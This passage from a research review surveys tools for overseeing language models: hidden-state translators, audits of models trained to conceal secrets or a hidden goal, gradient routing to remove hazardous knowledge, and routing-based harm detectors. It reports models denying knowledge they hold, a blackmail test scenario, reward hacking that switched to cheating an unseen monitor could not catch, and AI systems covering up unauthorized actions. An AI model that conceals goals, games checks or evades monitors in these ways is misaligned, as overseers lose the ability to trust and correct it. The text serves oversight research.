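These weaknesses complicate the tool's most prominent use, which is detecting when a model recognises a test but doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such recognition on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether these signs became less frequent when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The signs became less frequent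 or stayed level. This supports comparisons between tests, but it doesn't show that 26 percent is the true rate.

Compute also limits coverage. The tool writes about 500 tokens for every hidden state it reads, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. In a test where a model could blackmail an engineer, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. The descriptions revealed the model's awareness of the test less often than its own written reasoning did, apparently because the sample usually missed the relevant sentences. An overseer who samples hidden states can therefore miss even what the model has written openly.

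### Audits with a known answer

It is hard to judge tools on ordinary models, because nobody knows everything there is to find. Researchers therefore train models to have a secret and test whether an auditor can discover it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it:

| Secret | How the model acquires it | What the auditor has to guess |
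|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Training conversations that contain hints about the word but never the word itself | The word, in one attempt |
| An instruction, such as to reply in Polish | Encoded text in the prompt, which the model has learned to decode and obey | The instruction, in five attempts |
| The user's gender | Training answers that all suit either a man or a woman | Male or female, in one attempt |

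The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for and given the output of various tools. One tool, the logit lens, applies the matrix that produces the final word scores to a hidden state from an earlier layer, to show which words already score highly there. Another listed the SAE features most active at that point, giving less weight to features active on all kinds of text. Both consistently helped. In one example, the audited model wrote that it had no information about the user's gender, while its hidden states clearly indicated "female".

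A simpler technique worked best for all three kinds of secret and needed no access to hidden states. Cywiński and colleagues started the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. Training had taught the model not to disclose the secret in a normal answer, but evidently had not removed its tendency to complete that sentence correctly. The researchers also had some success making the model write the user's next message, since a user has no reason to keep the assistant's secret.

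*AuditBench* (2026) confirms this pattern on a larger scale, with 56 models whose hidden behaviours an AI agent investigates using different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that had other language models generate varied prompts for the target, and interpretability tools sometimes helped. Several tools that worked well by themselves did not make the agent more successful. Success also depended heavily on how the model was trained. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and additional training against disclosure made behaviours harder to find. Results from one kind of planted secret may therefore be poor evidence about other kinds, or about goals that nobody planted.

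*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) brings out hidden behaviours by changing a restricted set of a model's parameters. The researchers tried the method on seven *AuditBench* models, and it worked on all of them. They had chosen these from 13 because each showed its hidden behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B. These criteria were set in advance and are a sensible way to make sure there is something to find, but they exclude behaviours that appear only occasionally, which would worry an overseer just as much.

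### A hidden goal and a fictional study

The auditing test of natural language autoencoders used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been taught false facts and a hidden goal. Its training included synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor succeeded by establishing that the model had learned that its odd habits were errors reward models make.

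Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with the new tool, compared with less than 3 percent with other tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The new tool mainly helped auditors explain habits they had already noticed. It did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

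A success rate of 12 to 15 percent is a real advance on almost nothing, but most audits still failed to find a goal that was certainly there. If attempts were independent and each had a 13 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would have about a 94 percent chance of producing at least one correct report, but in a real audit nobody would know which report was correct.

Earlier research also helped the auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the tool to the layer where other researchers had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained the tool on a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned particular habits but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read, and training the tool for each candidate layer would take a lot of compute.

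It is also unclear where the descriptions got their information. They sometimes named the Oxford study, even for general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?", although the data used to train the tool never mentioned it. But the tool began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that training the tool drew out knowledge that the target had. It is hard to tell how much of that came from the hidden state and how much from the tool's weights. Either source would reveal what the target had learned, so the distinction may not matter to an auditor, but it matters to anyone using a description as evidence that the goal was active in a particular response.

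### No method produces an inventory

All of these tools need an input, and most read only what that input activates. Researchers can ask the model about a secret, write the start of its answer, or change some weights until a behaviour appears. In each case, they discover that the model has learned something by getting it to use that knowledge. No method takes a large model's weights and returns a list of what it has stored.

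The gap matters less when overseers know what they are looking for. A developer worried about nerve agents can ask the model about them in many ways, fine-tune it to answer, and read its hidden states while it does. If the model produces a working recipe, the developer knows it has the knowledge and doesn't need to find which weights supplied it. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent, but it becomes stronger as the attempts become more varied.

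Searching for something unexpected is much harder. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so an overseer who does not know the trigger may never see the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model might be unable to describe its own trigger even when other methods could detect it. Descriptions that showed no sign of a backdoor would then be misleading as well as incomplete.

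A tool that reads a network's hidden states can partly describe the content that is active as the network runs, but stored knowledge that isn't in use remains largely unreadable. A monitor that reads only the routing can't read the active content or the unused knowledge.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey describes a shift at Anthropic from trying to explain a model's mechanisms in full, which has proved difficult, to translating its activity into text, which has been more manageable. Anthropic's production monitors already build on translation tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

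The change also reflects Anthropic's needs. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what a model was thinking when it acted. A tool that reads hidden states suits this question because it concerns activity during a known event and doesn't require an inventory of the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found written reasoning less dependable. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

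The decision is therefore only weak evidence that a full explanation is impossible. A laboratory that has to investigate incidents this year would choose quicker methods even if it expected slower ones to succeed eventually. Cammarata, who has looked at many of the same kinds of network, has become more optimistic about understanding them neuron by neuron. A developer who must know now where a network stores a piece of dangerous knowledge may find it easier to train the network to keep it in a known place than to search for it afterwards.

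## Networks trained to keep knowledge in a known place

A developer can keep a piece of knowledge in a known place by deciding before training which weights will learn from which text. Deleting those weights should then remove that knowledge, even if nobody can read it.

### How gradient routing works

Training repeats two steps. In the forward pass, the network predicts each next token of a text. In the backward pass, the training software calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to improve the prediction. Normally every weight can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward pass alone but block part of the gradient, depending on the text. In its simplest form, the update for a text $x$ is

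$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L(x),$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ is the prediction error, and $m(x)$ is a mask that multiplies each weight's gradient by its own number. Suppose a developer adds five neurons to a layer of 100 and reserves them for virology. On a text labelled as virology, the mask is 1 for the new neurons' weights and 0 for the others, so only the new neurons learn. Other texts update all 105. After training, the developer deletes the five and trains briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

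The labels do not have to cover all the relevant text. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that entry later included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. In their account, the model starts to use the reserved weights for related text once those weights contain something useful, which leaves less error for other weights to correct.

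Absorption would give gradient routing an advantage over filtering, because a network trained on filtered data still learns from any hazardous document the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove a model's knowledge of children's stories that mention trees or forests. When some of those stories were unlabeled, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, but also made the model worse at other stories.

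The separation was weaker in a larger model, with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first did more damage outside virology, raising the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and 1.69 on virology text. They then trained the model on web text to repair it, and on two documents to try to restore its knowledge of virology. After this, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text and 0.03 higher on web text, a real but modest separation.

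### Confining hazardous knowledge during pretraining

The original version of the method blocks gradients at the neurons' activations, so some weights outside the reserved area can still learn from labelled text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, fixed this by blocking the gradients of the weights themselves. They also switch off the reserved weights on text known to be harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

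The leakage test used a model with 64 million parameters trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7 percent had leaked. With filtering, everything the filter misses counts as leakage. Spanish is unusually easy to tell from English, though, and biology overlaps much more with related subjects.

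The team trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. After deleting them, they trained the model on biology again to see how quickly the knowledge returned. The model took 350 steps to match an ordinary model, the same number as a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of unwanted subjects, took only 50. Reserving parts of the network for biology required 5 to 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general performance.

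Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave models separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of a model. No router is involved, so an overseer doesn't have to infer from the model's activity whether the virology module is running.

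Roland and colleagues score a model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With labels on only half of the training data, the ratio for switched-off subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. General knowledge of English helps to predict a virology paper, so a ratio of 0.60 does not mean the model has kept 60 percent of its virology. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method stayed close to filtering, and the ratio for removed subjects fell as models grew. But they point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which matters more for misuse.

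Some hazardous knowledge also enters the general weights by design. In the main experiment, text on the reserved subjects updated those weights about half the time, because stricter separation makes the model worse at a subject when its module is on. The missing labels were also probably easier to cope with than those from a real classifier, which would tend to miss particular kinds of document, such as a hazardous method buried in a harmless paper. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, none of the company's production models use the method, and some hazardous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

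Removing knowledge from a model also can't stop a user from supplying it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of their method. An overseer who has deleted a virology module therefore still has to monitor the model's inputs.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

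These methods all require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead modified three already trained MoE models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. They added eight experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that were more active on hazardous text than on ordinary text. They then trained the models further, letting hazardous text update only the new experts and rewarding the router for sending such text to them.

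With this method, the developer assigns a meaning to the choice of an expert in advance, whereas in ordinary MoE models researchers have to guess it afterwards. The new experts' share of the routing weight rose from 17–27 percent to 65–76 percent on biosecurity text, but reached only 35–47 percent on cybersecurity text. On ordinary text, it stayed at about 20 percent or less. These are averages over collections of text, and Jin and colleagues did not test whether a disguised request would take the same route.

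Deleting the new experts was not enough to remove the knowledge. The table shows scores on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing would score 25 percent:

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
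| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, which are then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

Deletion alone removed between 16 and 35 percent of the score above chance. The knowledge behind the rest was in the original experts, or in attention and other shared parts that no router selects, so a routing log might not show when a model uses it.

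Jin and colleagues emphasise how little knowledge returned after fine-tuning, but their main figures, in the fifth row, come from fine-tuning the complete model and then deleting the new experts. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts to absorb the new learning. In the fourth row, which is closer to that person's situation, much of the knowledge came back even though the fine-tuning data left out the life sciences. A deliberate attempt to restore it would presumably recover more.

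### Confining behaviour

The same technique can confine a behaviour as well as knowledge. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied it to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that allowed three ways of cheating, and used a monitor that detected only one. When they penalised detected cheating, the model switched to a kind the monitor did not detect and used it about 26 percent of the time. When they instead let detected cheating update only a removable set of neurons, the model cheated openly during training but almost never after they deleted those neurons.

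This result provides little evidence about absorption, because the undetected kinds of cheating never became common. The model was already earning the reward in the way the monitor could detect. In smaller models that did use undetected tricks during training, deletion reduced those too, but Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak. In their largest experiment, they used Qwen3-32B and labelled a fifth of the cheating examples. The resulting model never cheated on 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to, while the untrained model cheated about 30 percent of the time. Without such a prompt, the method had no clear advantage. The team also trained only one model with each method.

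### Networks with very few connections

Gradient routing controls where knowledge goes but doesn't make it readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the computation simple enough to follow. They trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

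One circuit, which needs only nine connections, closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects quotation marks of either type, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The head attends to the opening mark whichever type it is, so control and content are cleanly separate in this circuit.

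Reading a circuit can also reveal how a model will fail. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and do not expect them ever to match the best ordinary models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of the computation in these small models remain unexplained. It may be more realistic to train a sparse model to imitate a large one in one important area, such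 as deception.

It is also uncertain whether the full model uses these circuits. In a replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, an Anthropic fellow searched for a circuit that predicts "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet the search found about 30 parts that did it with over 95 percent accuracy. Removing everything else can evidently create a mechanism that the full model never used. The replication attributes this problem to the search method rather than to sparse training, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a person can explain many of the remaining weights one by one, unlike those of ordinary models. However, sparsity alone may not make a model easier to interpret. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, removed weights from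 already trained image models and found no systematic gain in interpretability.

### Facts in a separate memory

Other researchers move facts out of the network. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a small annotator model that finds facts about people, places and other entities in the training text and puts them in a database. The language model learns to look these facts up instead of memorising them. It predicted text better and stated facts more accurately than an ordinary model, with no loss of language understanding.

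*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the model search a database with vectors, which are more flexible than fixed queries. Its 360-million-parameter model matched GPT-4o mini and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. This shows that a network has to memorise little if it can consult a good database.

An overseer of such a model gets a log of the facts the model retrieved and can correct or delete a database entry without retraining. Vector queries are harder to read than queries in words, so the log would be most useful as a record of the retrieved facts. Any fact the annotator misses stays in the training text, where the network can memorise it. Skills and procedures are also harder to move into a database than facts about entities. A database could hold the name of a toxin while the network's weights held the practical knowledge to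 make it.

DeepSeek has built look-up memory on a much larger scale, but inside the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) argues that ordinary models waste computation on recall, since they need several layers to recognise a name like "Diana, Princess of Wales". DeepSeek's module, Engram, uses a fixed formula to turn the last few tokens into row numbers in large tables, then fetches a learned vector from each row. A gate compares the result with the hidden state. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that the gate suppresses the result when the two don't match. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion parameters in two of these modules, and *NGM* (2026) notes a similar design in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

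Engram separates memory from computation, but it is much less useful to an overseer than a database of facts would be. The text alone determines which rows the network looks up, so a log of the lookups adds no information to a transcript. The rows contain vectors rather than statements, and unrelated phrases have to share them. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases, while each table in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about 16 million rows. Deleting a row could therefore affect many other phrases, and the rest of the network may have learned the same facts.

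The gate adds some information because it shows how much the model used what it fetched. It tends to open for names and set phrases, so an overseer might learn from it that the model had recognised the name of a nerve agent, but not whether the model knew how to make one.

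## Trials of detectors that see only routing

In 2026, two teams built detectors that use only routing records to identify harmful requests. Both teams' detectors did well on benchmarks, which is surprising because Zhang and colleagues had found that a model uses nearly the same experts whether it refuses a request or complies.

### Counting the work each expert does

Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ROUTESCAN*, designed their detector for a regulator who wants to check a cloud service for misuse without seeing anyone's prompts. The detector uses a signal from the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. While the model reads a prompt, each expert receives some of the tokens, and the GPU launches threads, small parallel units of work, in proportion to the number of tokens. In OLMoE, the thread counts rose linearly with the token counts in the model's routing log, so anyone who can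 count threads can work out how many tokens each expert processed.

The detector first converts these counts to shares. If $n_{l,e}$ is the load on expert *e* in layer *l*, the feature is

$$p_{l,e} = \frac{n_{l,e}}{\sum_{e'} n_{l,e'}}.$$

The software also records four numbers per layer that describe how many experts ran and how evenly they shared the load, bringing the total for OLMoE to 1,088 numbers per request. These numbers omit the order of the tokens and the path each token took, so they are much coarser than the expert paths that Ye and colleagues studied. The software then keeps the features that consistently separate harmful from harmless requests across several datasets, and uses logistic regression to turn them into a risk score.

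Lv and colleagues made their harmless examples by replacing the malicious words in harmful prompts. In a preliminary test, a method that ignored the labels placed harmful prompts close to their harmless versions. A method that used the labels found a direction that separated the two groups with an $F_1$ of 0.892, compared with 0.67 for calling every prompt harmful.

For the main trial, they trained the detector on several benchmarks and tested it on one they had left out. They report AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The ranges cover four benchmarks and two types of GPU:

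| Model | AUROC | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.976–0.999 | 89–96% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.950–0.989 | 88–95% |
| OLMoE | 0.919–0.999 | 85–98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.927–0.998 | 85–96% |

These are strong results for such a coarse signal, but it is unclear what the detector responds to. The harmful and harmless prompts differ in exactly the words that Lv and colleagues replaced, and different words can go to different experts whatever the user intends. The trial would have been more informative if it had compared the detector with a simple classifier that reads the words. The benchmarks probably also share many subjects, so a new benchmark is an easier test than a new kind of harm.

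The jailbreak results raise a similar doubt. The detector was trained on jailbreaks from one method and had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on jailbreaks from two others. But the harmless prompts in this test were plain requests with no jailbreak wording, so a detector that only recognised elaborate wording would also have scored well.

Lv and colleagues found that rankings transferred better than thresholds. In the worst case, their detector had an AUROC of 0.954 but an accuracy of only 85 percent. It also records routing only while the model reads the prompt, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick had found that routing on a prompt poorly predicts routing during the answer.

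### Reading router scores before the model answers

*Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A harmless picture and a harmless question can together make a dangerous request. The detector applies logistic regression to the router scores from every layer at the last token of the prompt, a total of 6,144 numbers in Qwen3-VL. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, the system refuses before the model writes anything.

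The first row of the table gives the share of safe requests refused, and the next four give the share of harmful requests that got past the safeguards:

| Image | Text | Together | Qwen3-VL alone | With detector | Kimi-VL alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | 3.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Safe | Safe | Harmful | 50.5% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| Safe | Harmful | Harmful | 15.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 0.5% |
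| Harmful | Safe | Harmful | 84.5% | 14.5% | 93.0% | 13.5% |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | 15.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| Overall error (average) | | | 33.6% | 4.4% | 67.8% | 5.4% |

All the other safeguards that Yang and colleagues tried had much higher overall error. For Qwen3-VL, the best of them was a safety prompt, with an error of 23.1 percent, and for Kimi-VL it was fine-tuning, with 25.0 percent.

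The overall error makes cautious detectors look better than they are, because four of the five categories are harmful. A system that refused everything would have an error of 20 percent. It would also match the detector's perfect results on two other benchmarks, which Yang and colleagues used only to measure how many unsafe requests got through. On a general exam with images, adding the detector lowered Kimi-VL's accuracy from 43 to 37 percent, which suggests that the detector blocked a fair number of ordinary questions.

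Yang and colleagues ran a harder test by leaving one category out of training. When the detector was trained without examples of a harmful image with a safe question, 83.4 percent of those requests got through, almost as many as with no detector. When it was trained without examples of safe parts that combine into a harmful request, the share of those requests that got through rose from 2 to 32 percent. Requests with harmful text remained easy to detect even when their category was left out.

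### One harmful request in a thousand

In real use, harmful requests are much rarer than in a benchmark. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that harmful requests are spread evenly over the four categories. The share of refusals that are correct is then

$$\frac{0.001 \times \text{detection rate}}{0.001 \times \text{detection rate} + 0.999 \times \text{false-refusal rate}}.$$

If 100 of 100,000 requests to Qwen3-VL were harmful, the system would stop about 96 of them. It would also refuse about 5,500 of the 99,900 safe requests (5.5 percent), so only one refusal in 58 would be correct. With Kimi-VL's false-refusal rate of 12 percent, the system would refuse about 12,000 safe requests, and one refusal in 126 would be correct.

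The detector causes only some of these refusals, since Qwen3-VL refuses 3 percent of safe requests without it. The detector adds 2.5 percentage points, which still means 26 more safe requests refused for every harmful one stopped. Ordinary traffic may be easier to classify than safe requests from a safety benchmark, but the false-refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for half of the refusals to be correct.

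The detector looks more useful as a first filter than as a basis for refusing requests. It adds almost no computation, because the model computes the router scores anyway. The system could send the 5,600 flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check, which would then have to examine about one-eighteenth of the traffic.

### How a small shift can be easy to detect

*RASET* (2026) agrees with Zhang and colleagues that a change of topic alters routing far more than a change of intent. This doesn't contradict the detectors' results, because a classifier does not need a large shift. It needs a shift that is consistent and stands out from the other variation in the same direction. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average routing features of harmful and harmless requests, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within each group. A linear classifier with weights $w$ separates the groups by

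$$d = \frac{w^{\top}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}}$$

standard deviations. For normally distributed features, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Topic can move the features a long way in other directions without changing $d$.

Many tiny shifts can also add up. Suppose that harmful intent shifts the load on each of 1,024 experts by a tenth of a standard deviation and that the loads vary independently. The load on one expert would give an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. Combining all the loads would multiply the separation $d$ by $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, raising it to 3.2 and the AUROC to 0.99. The two groups would still look almost identical if only their most-used experts were compared.

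Real expert loads are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, but Yang and colleagues found a similarly spread-out signal. Their detector refused 5.5 percent of safe requests when it used all 128 experts per layer and 10.7 percent when it used only eight chosen at random. With eight, it missed only slightly more harmful requests. The detector was also usable when it read only the early, middle or late layers.

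### Routing compared with the full hidden state

A linear probe on router scores is also a linear probe on the hidden state that the router receives, because

$$w^{\top} r = w^{\top} R h = (R^{\top} w)^{\top} h.$$

A detector that sees only routing is limited to the part of the hidden state that the router uses, so the best possible probe on the full hidden state at the same layer can never do worse. In practice, a probe with fewer inputs may still do better because it is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

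Wang, Fayyaz and Peng measured what the restriction costs in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained probes to tell from a single token which of their six reasoning activities the model was engaged in. The scores are $F_1$ values averaged over the activities:

| What the probe receives | Numbers per token | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always guesses the commonest activity) | 0 | 0.096 |
| Router scores from the best layer | 128 | 0.608 |
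| Hidden state from the best layer | 2,048 | 0.658 |
| Router scores from nine layers | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Hidden states from the same nine layers, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 |

Using one router lowers performance by five points, but using nine together causes no measurable loss. The researchers also compared routing with word content, which the thread-count trial did not do. On whole sentences, probes on router scores reached 0.709 and a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.566, so for this task at least, routing contains information beyond vocabulary.

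Yang and colleagues compared their detector with a probe on Qwen3-VL's hidden state. The detector had an overall error of 4.4 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for the probe. Nearly all of the difference came from safe requests, of which the probe refused 9.5 percent. This is weak evidence that routing works better than hidden states, because the detector used scores from all 48 layers and the probe used only the last layer's hidden state.

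These results also weaken the idea that a routing record shows control and little else. Each router responds to only a small part of the hidden state, but a monitor that collects the scores from all 48 routers may be reading much of the model's content.

### Words in the routing record

Nuriyev and Kulp showed that a list of which experts ran, even without the routing scores, can reveal much of a user's text. They advise companies to protect such lists as carefully as the text. Replacing some of the recorded choices with random experts made the text harder to recover but didn't prevent recovery. They have not established how well their method works on long texts, or tested whether a decoder for one model works on another.

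Thread counts totalled over a whole prompt reveal less. Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct invented medical prompts from these totals and never recovered an exact name, date or diagnosis. Their classifier could still rank cancer-related prompts above others with an AUROC of about 0.75, even in kinds of scenario it had not been trained on. A regulator who received only the totals would therefore learn something about users' health, but not enough to identify individual cases reliably.

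This leakage makes a detector's success harder to interpret. If the expert choices encode most of the words in a request, a classifier may simply be detecting dangerous words. It would then be monitoring content, even though its only input is routing.

### Wrong steps, false answers and garbled text

Other teams have used routing to look for errors. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) trained probes on router scores to tell correct steps in a written solution from wrong ones. The probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.88 in eight MoE models.

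They then tested whether the models' own judgements depend on this signal. While a model judged whether a step was correct, the researchers replaced its router scores with scores recorded on a step from another problem, once using a correct step and once a wrong one. If the judgement depended on what the probe detects, the wrong step's scores should have pushed the model further towards "incorrect" than the correct step's scores did. Replacing the scores at one layer produced no such difference in any of nine models, and replacing them at every layer produced a clear difference only in gpt-oss-20b. Replacing the hidden state at a single layer produced one in eight of the nine. Routing predicts errors in these models, but an overseer could not expect to improve their judgements by adjusting it.

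A simpler signal is the router's confidence, meaning the share of total probability it gives to its top-ranked experts. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, found that reasoning steps with high and steady confidence tended to be better. In 13 of 18 comparisons, routing features identified bad steps more accurately than the probabilities of the model's output words did. Models trained to score reasoning judged the steps, so the comparisons measure agreement with those models. In a more direct test, three MoE models started again from the step where their routers were least confident. Their average scores on six benchmarks were 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than with the best alternative method.

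Router confidence also falls on unusual input. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 web texts and found that the routers' highest probabilities dropped. They argue that training aligns a router with the directions in which ordinary hidden states vary. Garbled text produces states that lie less along those directions, so the experts' scores move closer together. The drop could serve as an alarm for corrupted input that takes little compute, but shuffled text is an extreme case. They did not test fluent requests on unfamiliar subjects, which would matter more to an overseer.

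A router's low confidence is also a poor sign that an answer is false. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, measured router entropy, which is high when a router spreads its probability across many experts. As a detector of false answers, it had an AUROC of 0.565 in OLMoE and 0.327 in Gemma 4, where true answers tended to have higher entropy than false ones. Their full detector reached 0.88 and 0.91, but it also uses hidden states, attention and the experts' outputs. A measure of how evenly an answer used the experts reached 0.824 in Gemma 4 but only 0.599 in OLMoE, so even the better routing signals may not work as well in other models.

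### Harmful requests and harmful aims

The two detectors of harmful requests classify the user's request before the model writes anything, and neither was trained on examples of a model pursuing its own aims. If a model intended to sabotage a harmless coding task, a detector that correctly classified the request as harmless would raise no alarm.

Neither team tested deception, but results from a detector with access to much more than routing suggest that deception would be difficult to detect from routing alone. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used a probe on the activations of two Llama models. The probe separated deceptive from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 when the model had been instructed to deceive, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when it deceived without being instructed to. The probe may mostly have learned to detect the instruction,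 which is again something in the request. Spontaneous deception also made up only 4 to 9 percent of the deceptive answers in the test data, and if it was equally rare in training, the probe had few examples to learn from.

A working detector also doesn't give a person any control logic to read. The detector for Qwen3-VL consists of 6,145 fitted numbers, and Yang and colleagues found almost no relation between its weights and the experts that a separate method had identified as relevant to safety. Nobody could have predicted from those weights that a detector trained without harmful images paired with safe questions would miss five out of six of those pairs. Yang and colleagues learned this only by retraining the detector without that category and testing it.

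## Whether routing monitors could support a safety case, and what they would miss

A detector's good benchmark results help justify releasing a model only if they support an argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Developers of the most capable models have begun to write such arguments, called safety cases. Including a routing monitor in one would require evidence that it strengthens the argument.

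### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses a standard definition of a safety case: an evidence-based argument that a system is safe for one stated use in one stated setting. A model that is safe for summarising medical notes may not be safe for setting an infusion pump, so each use needs its own case. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, and the United Kingdom was the first country to introduce them formally. Engineers start the document when development begins and update it until they retire the system.

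A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "This model will not lead hospital staff to give a dangerous dose." Nobody can test that directly, so engineers divide it into narrower claims, for example that the model knows the correct doses and that a monitor blocks incorrect ones. Evidence such as test results supports the narrowest claims. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, using a standard called Goal Structuring Notation.

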